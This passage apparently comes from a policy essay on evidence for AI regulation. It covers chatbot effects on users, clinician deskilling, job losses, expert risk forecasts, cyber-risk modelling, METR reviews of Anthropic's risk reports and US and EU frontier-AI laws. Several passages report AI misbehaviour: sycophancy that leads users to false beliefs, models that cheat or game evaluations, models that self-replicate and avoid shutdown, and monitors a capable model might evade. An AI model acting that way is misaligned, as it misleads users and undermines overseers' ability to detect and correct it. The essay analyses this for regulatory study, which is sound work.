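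The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", and the severe cases matter most here.

These rates describe the potential for harm. A patient who relies on a doctor's view of an illness could also be harmed, but usually isn't. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% that users had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

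Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Those who seemed to regret their actions were less satisfied, but those who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably, so a regulator who relied on complaints would hear little from them.

The share of conversations with at least moderate potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it cannot tell why. The trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and users may have changed what they rate. For example, as models made fewer ordinary mistakes, people may have sent less feedback about those mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of rated conversations.

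A regulator could not have carried out this study, because it has neither the conversations nor the users' ratings. A company can see which version of a model someone used, how it responded and how often they came back, but not whether they later went to hospital or lost their job. A health ministry may have the hospital records without knowing which patients used a chatbot. Because of Anthropic's privacy rules, even its own researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person who became more dependent over several months.

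### Doctors who got used to AI

Loss of skill is easier to measure in a job where someone already measures performance. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and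 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Critics doubted that AI had caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also questions whether doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

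Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that doctors had more work in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that nobody recorded. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or AI made up for only part of a real loss of skill.

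If the loss was real, it could mislead a regulator who relied on a randomised trial. A regulator who compared only the days with and without AI after its introduction would have seen 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, and concluded that AI helped, when it was repairing damage it had caused.

A later Norwegian trial is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The detection rate did not change significantly for either experienced or less experienced doctors. The result for experienced doctors is consistent with a modest loss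 of skill, but probably not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. A single study is weak evidence for restricting the device, though it is a good reason to run a larger trial.

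Few jobs have a measure of skill like the adenoma detection rate. Nobody routinely records how many bad clauses a young lawyer spots without AI, so a decline could go unmeasured for years. Someone also has to decide which lost skills matter. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as a loss of power over one's life when people who navigate by satellite can no longer steer by the stars. A doctor's ability to spot adenomas without AI matters more, because a cyberattack or computer failure could make the AI unavailable without warning.

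### White-collar jobs that never appeared

The largest estimates concern work. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026) estimates that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published the report with RAISE US, a non-profit that supports training for workers affected by AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the country had about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the earlier path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers believe the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

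The estimate depends on the earlier trend, which serves as the background rate. The gap is about 4.5% of the expected number of jobs. If growth in white-collar employment had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the whole gap.

The researchers mention other possible explanations, including higher interest rates, which discourage companies from expanding, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The dates do not help to separate these from the effects of AI, because American interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading.

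Entry-level vacancies provide somewhat better evidence because industries that use AI widely can be compared with the economy as a whole. In those industries, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the whole economy it barely changed. This is consistent with AI taking over junior work. But the industries that adopted AI fastest may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic, and the average includes those years.

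*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the partners of RAISE US, so the group that produced the estimate is not hostile to AI companies. The estimate shows that white-collar work has changed, but it cannot show how much of the change is due to AI. Graduates who cannot find work cannot tell either, because they do not know which jobs would have existed without AI.

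### How to create a comparison

Facebook's early growth gave researchers a kind of comparison they lack for AI. Starting in 2004, the site opened to American colleges a few at a time, and many colleges already surveyed their students about mental health. In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared the answers at colleges that had Facebook with those at colleges that didn't have it yet. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on average. They could detect such a small effect because the surveys had started before Facebook did and colleges got access at different times.

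The comparison was an accident of how the company expanded, and the results took 18 years. A regulator could arrange one deliberately by having a company release a new companion chatbot first in regions chosen at random, and everywhere else six months later. Researchers would then calculate

effect = (change in early regions) − (change in late regions)

Suppose new prescriptions for antidepressants rose from 40 to 46 per 1,000 people in the early regions and from 40 to 43 in the late ones. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 3 per 1,000. A recession that affected all regions equally would not change this estimate. The regulator would need many regions, since a factory closure in one region could distort a comparison between only two.

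Researchers have already used control sites to study AI in colonoscopy. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes a study that compared about 107,000 examinations at sites that received AI with about 227,000 at sites that did not, including examinations from before and after AI was introduced. Having AI available was associated with 22% higher odds of finding an adenoma. If the Polish study had included similar clinics without AI, the screening programme's suspension would have affected both groups, so researchers could have subtracted its effect.

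Staggered releases would work less well for measuring effects on jobs, because companies in different regions compete for the same customers. They would also fail if people in regions still waiting for the release used another company's chatbot. Six months would be too short to learn whether trainees ever become good at their profession.

To measure slow effects like these, researchers need baselines from before people adopt the technology. The Norwegian trial could draw on a national registry that already recorded how often doctors found polyps. Other professions could start testing a sample of new recruits each year on work done without AI. These tests would come too late to show how people worked before ChatGPT, but they could provide a baseline for the next large change in what AI can do.

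Outside researchers would also need access to company data. With users' consent, they could match records of chatbot use with health records on a secure computer and publish only the totals. Companies would have to keep their definitions stable, or at least measure old and new data in the same way. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be directly comparable with its past ones, which would make it hard to tell whether users' distress was rising.

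### Whether approval is the right tool

One can take all of these harms seriously and still think regulators should not consider them when deciding whether to approve a model. That view is persuasive for jobs. A model's effect on employment depends on what employers do with it, and no test before release can predict that. Refusing one model would achieve little if companies could use another. An agency of technical experts also probably should not decide how many clerks a country needs. New ulcer drugs took away much of the work of stomach surgeons from the late 1970s, and the FDA had no reason to count that against the drugs. Unemployment benefits and training can help people who lose work whatever the cause, so a government can act before it knows how much of the 1.5 million is due to AI.

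Hospitals and medical regulators are also well placed to deal with loss of skill among doctors. Hospitals can require doctors to carry out some examinations without AI, and regulators can ask the maker of a device to study its effect on the people who use it.

Existing law is weaker where the harm is to users' mental health. To win damages in an American court, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. In the example of the chatbot that raises depression from 10% to 10.5%, the probability that it caused any one user's depression is 5 in 105, or less than 5%. All 500,000 people harmed by the chatbot could therefore lose in court. Consumer and health agencies do not always need proof about an individual, but they do need the company's usage data.

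Mental health and independent judgement are also more closely tied to the model itself, because they depend partly on how its developer trained it. Sharma and colleagues found that models most often led users to false beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. A developer can test for this before release, and a regulator could refuse to approve a companion chatbot that did it often. The effect on a whole population would still appear only later, so the developer would have to release the chatbot in stages and share the data as a condition of approval. Drug companies have often left promised follow-up studies unfinished, which suggests that the regulator should be able to halt the wider release until the results arrive.

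## Expert estimates and risk models

Trials, incident reports and population data describe harms that have already happened. No AI system has yet permanently escaped human control, so regulators have no cases from which to calculate a rate. They can instead ask experts to judge how likely such an escape is, or break the event into steps and estimate the likelihood of each.

### How a drug advisory committee votes

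The FDA relies on expert judgement too. For a difficult decision it can call an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives. They read the trial data, question the company in public and vote on specific questions. The agency usually follows the vote, but it doesn't have to.

In February 2005, a few months after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, 32 advisers met to consider it and two similar painkillers. They agreed unanimously that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events. They then voted 17 to 15 that its benefits could still justify selling it, though Merck never brought it back. Ten of the 32 had recently consulted for companies that made these drugs, and without them the vote would have been 14 to 8 against.

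The advisers disagreed about how much heart risk people should accept in return for pain relief, but the trials had shown that the risk existed. Experts on AI catastrophe have no comparable data, and their estimates of the risk itself can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In the best-known survey, from October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those it reached replied, 2,778 in all. It asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. When the question specified the next 100 years, the median was again 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high figures.

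Answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10%, although this narrower question should have produced lower answers, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The researchers also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The date was 2116 for a nearly equivalent question about when machines could take over every occupation. Because a small change in wording can move a forecast by 69 years, a regulator should not read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

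In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, but that nobody knew how to make a sound one (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, 2026). He was largely agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who put the chance above 10% within ten years. A few days later, Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that experts were guessing at the odds by instinct, and that the honest range was somewhere well above 1% and well below 99% (Wood, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, 2026).

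Shaw (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called Hinton's usual figure of 10% to 20% unscientific and wrong. Huang has a point, since no measurement supports that figure, though none supports a figure near zero either. Hinton's range is still informative. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so if he is right about the lower end, regulators have a serious problem whatever the exact number.

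### Forecasters with a track record

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments about elections, wars and other events whose outcomes the organisers could check within months or a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds. In the results, published in 2023, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

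Months of argument had barely narrowed the gap, so the institute ran a smaller exercise with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most useful event they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about a twentieth of the gap. The two groups were much closer about the distant future, putting the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes within a thousand years at 30% and 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

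In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against events. Superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Participants who did better on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest, so the results don't suggest that the more worried participants understood AI better. The institute has since started a standing panel of AI specialists who make regular forecasts. These should help identify who is good at predicting AI progress, but that may not settle who is right about catastrophe.

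Each group has a plausible reason to discount the other's estimates. People who fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers, and superforecasters learned their caution on questions where the past was a good guide. Their disagreement shows that the evidence is too weak to get well-informed people to agree, even after months of discussion. It doesn't show that the risk is small or that the correct estimate lies between theirs.

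A regulator can't solve the problem by averaging either, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for small probabilities, is √(0.2 × 0.0012), or about 1.5%, less than a sixth as large.

Even 75 years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right. The sceptics put the probability of no catastrophe by 2100 at 99.88%, and the concerned group put it at 80%, so that outcome would favour the sceptics' view by a ratio of only 1.25.

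### Multiplying the parts of a cyberattack

Estimates for computer crime can draw on data as well as instinct, because attacks happen every day and some victims report them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They did this because, in their view, developers usually measure an AI model's abilities and then add safeguards without estimating the harm, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

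For each kind of attack, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. For example, an attacker has to get into the network before running malicious code there. They first estimate the harm with little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and an expert's review.

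The researchers then estimated how AI changes the four quantities, using scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of a model's ability. For one kind of attack, they asked nine cybersecurity experts what each quantity would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. In a Delphi study, the experts gave ranges, discussed their differences and answered again. For the other kinds of attack, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

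The result is a difference between two products. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) writes it as

extra harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N is the number of attacks, P the chance that each succeeds and h the damage from a success. The values marked 1 are with AI and those marked 0 without it.

Some invented round numbers show how the uncertainty grows. Suppose experts know each quantity to within a factor of two in either direction, which is optimistic. A single multiplier represents all the ways AI increases the number of successful attacks, to keep the example short.

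| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts by each per year | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Multiplier due to AI | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Total damage per year | $9.4 million | $300 million | $9.6 billion |

The highest total is about a thousand times the lowest, although no single row varies by more than a factor of four. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to find the spread of the totals. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor of two for each quantity becomes a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, for the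 total, and the plausible range is $64 million to $1.4 billion.

The errors may not be independent, though, because an expert who underestimates AI will probably underestimate its effect on both the number of attackers and their chance of success. Subtracting the harm without AI also makes the multiplier especially important. With every other row at its middle value, a multiplier of 1.5 means $50 million of extra damage and a multiplier of 6 means $500 million, so a fourfold uncertainty in the multiplier becomes a tenfold uncertainty in the added harm.

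*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general method, combines the simulations from different experts so that the final spread includes their disagreements. In the hacking study, the experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the tasks got harder. The simulated experts usually predicted less extra harm than the human experts, and with more confidence, so a regulator who used them to save money could end up with a range that was too narrow.

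According to the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing numbers still lets experts find out exactly where they disagree, which seems right. Two people who put a risk at 20% and 0.12% may not know what to discuss next, but if they find that they differ only about the number of attackers, they can look for evidence.

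The method works only until a model solves every task in the benchmark. After that, a much better model gets the same score, and the estimate of harm stops rising. The method is also little help with loss of control, because there are no past cases from which to fill in the first row, so estimates again face Knightian uncertainty.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

When experts can't calculate a probability, they can still write down their reasons and let others criticize those reasons. Anthropic does this in its risk reports. It published the second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. One part addresses, in eight numbered claims, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting nearly all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely".

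Four lines of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how Anthropic trained the models being assessed, and tests of those models' behaviour. Anthropic judges that each line alone makes misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. If the four lines were independent and each halved the odds of misalignment, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth, but the reduction could be far smaller if all four failed for the same reason. Evaluation awareness might cause such a failure, since it could make several kinds of evidence look better at once. Anthropic lists it as a limitation, and METR (2026) had raised it in March as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report.

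Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", after previously rating it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Such words are useful only if everyone gives them the same meaning. On European drug labels, "very rare" means that a side effect affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out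 of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

That reassurance is fragile. It is as if a regulator accepted a drug because the dose was too weak to hurt anyone, while the company planned to raise the dose every few months. METR has itself measured how quickly abilities are growing, so its agreement in October is little evidence about the following year's models.

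Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, whereas an FDA reviewer can demand the underlying trial data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

METR has also agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's first risk report that covers AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed and the answer options were too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including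 its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

By November METR had much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can check little of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion especially useful.

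In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. She wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. AI companies have legitimate secrets, as drug companies do. But the FDA normally publishes briefing documents before an advisory committee meets, so outsiders can see much of what the members are voting on.

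### What nuclear engineers can count

Nuclear engineers also estimate the likelihood of accidents that have hardly ever happened, by combining the rates of failures that happen often enough to count. Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years, and an emergency generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the reactor has two generators that fail independently, both will fail to start once in 10,000 attempts. The reactor would then lose both outside and emergency power about once in 200,000 years (1/20 × 1/10,000).

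This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If one in ten generator failures has a cause that also disables the other generator, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, both will fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and the result becomes about once in 20,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

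An American government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen applied this method to whole reactors in 1975. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Three years later, an official review led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that it had greatly understated their uncertainty. But the study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its overall estimate. It identified small leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

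Experience now provides a check on the total. The world's commercial reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). This rate of one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years is about five times the study's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American designs and the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause. Still, a fivefold error is small compared with the gap between 0.12% and 20%.

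Few parts of a frontier model have known failure rates, as pumps and generators do. Nobody can look up how often alignment training fails, and each new model may behave differently from the last. The safeguards around a model are easier to measure. Anthropic, for example, evaluates the automated monitoring that looks for misbehaviour when its staff use its models. If one monitor missed 10 of 100 planted examples and a second, independent monitor also missed 10, about one example would get past both. A regulator could ask for such figures today, but they would be less reliable than the figures for generators, because the planted examples include only misbehaviour that somebody has imagined, and a capable model might learn to avoid both monitors in the same way.

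## What current rules count as a dangerous AI system

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. Each had to use criteria that an official can check, such as how much computing power went into training a model or whether its developer published a document on time, in place of whether the model is dangerous.

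### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The law is about "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

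- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An official can count the deaths and the dollars lost after a disaster, but somebody has to judge beforehand whether the risk is "foreseeable and material". The law sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. One forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and another who puts it at 20% could both apply the definition honestly and disagree about whether it covers a given model.

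The definition gives more guidance on what to compare a model with. Information from a model does not count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). Because the comparison is with sources such as textbooks and websites, a developer cannot excuse a new model by showing that it reveals only slightly more than the previous one.

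The definition may not cover a cyberattack if a person oversees the model, however much damage the attack does. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network is overseeing it. The definition clearly covers helping a human attacker only when the help involves one of the listed weapons. Yet the White House was alarmed about Mythos largely because of what human attackers could do with it.

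Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them and how it protects the model's weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and summarises the result, whereas a drug company agrees on a trial's endpoint with FDA staff.

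The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow the developer's own framework. These penalties make previously voluntary promises enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to promise little, since violations of a vague framework are harder to prove. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have some of the same duties, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for smaller developers that violate them. The law also does not let the state block a release.

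### What "a single incident" leaves out

If criminals used a model in 2,000 separate attacks that each caused $1 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A chatbot that caused 500,000 extra cases of depression would not qualify either, because the cases would arise one at a time and the model would have done none of the three listed things. Lost skills and lost jobs would be excluded for the same reasons.

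Most of the drug disasters would fail the same test. Rofecoxib and thalidomide each harmed thousands of people, but one patient or one pregnancy at a time. These harms would count only if "a single incident" could cover the whole period a product was on sale. SB 53 does not define "incident", so it is also unclear whether a computer worm that spreads through 10,000 companies would be one incident or 10,000.

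A developer could comply fully with SB 53 while its model did widespread damage, so compliance is poor evidence that a model is harmless. The law's wording is still defensible, because the legislature was aiming at catastrophes, and a single event gives investigators something to examine and a date from which to count reporting deadlines. Other laws, such as consumer protection laws, may suit diffuse harms better.

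### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's computing threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

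Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical, but their wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which could give New York a stronger case against a vague document. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

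Under one New York rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois has a similar filing rule, and on 6 July 2026 it became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and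 can see unredacted documents.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have the model attempt a dangerous task ten times before each release. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran ten attempts and recorded ten failures. But a model that succeeds 20% of the time would still fail all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the law does not require the auditor to judge whether ten attempts were enough. FDA inspectors also check how drug trials are conducted, but FDA reviewers then decide whether the results justify selling the drug.

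### Why the laws count computing power

Engineers can estimate the computing power needed to train a typical language model before they start:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold but above the European one of 10²⁵.

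Computing power has been a rough guide to ability, because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros. When California's technology department reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, the law directs it to consider whether developers can tell early if they are covered, whether the calculation is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power does well on the first two, but companies often keep their figures secret, which makes verification harder.

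A threshold of this kind becomes less accurate over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a model with that ability could fall below California's threshold.

Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on the answers of a large one. The state laws count the operations used to train and modify a model, but do not mention the operations another model used to produce its training data. They also do not count the computing power used to run a model, although longer runs and better tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. The laws probably would not cover a model that only designs proteins, whatever its size, because they apply only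 to general-purpose models.

Computing power is an even worse guide to how a model behaves. AISI found no clear link between how capable models are and how often they cheat, so using computing power as a proxy for capability will not identify the models that cheat most. The threshold is a reasonable way to choose which developers to examine first, provided that somebody then tests their models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller or less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

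### The European Union's broader definition

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk, and Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists factors it can consider, including the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission could therefore designate a small but dangerous model if it knew about it.

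The definition of systemic risk in SpringLex's *Article 93* covers significant effects on the EU market, including through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", if they can spread at scale. The harm need not come from a single incident, so half a million extra cases of depression could count. But the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models, and a company might reply that a much weaker chatbot would have caused just as many cases. Because the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial losses, an official would also have to decide what is "significant" and distinguish the extra cases from depression with other causes.

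Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out steps for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they meet the duties in some other way. The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation of large populations is closer to a diffuse harm than anything in the American definitions. Signatories must state in advance how much risk they will accept and justify that level, and they normally report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release it. As in California, the company proposes the standard, but in the EU a regulator can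 challenge it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it ignores the request.

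The AI Office may use these powers sparingly. The European Commission has described technical discussions with companies as the office's "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027, but not its rules for general-purpose models.

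| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission |
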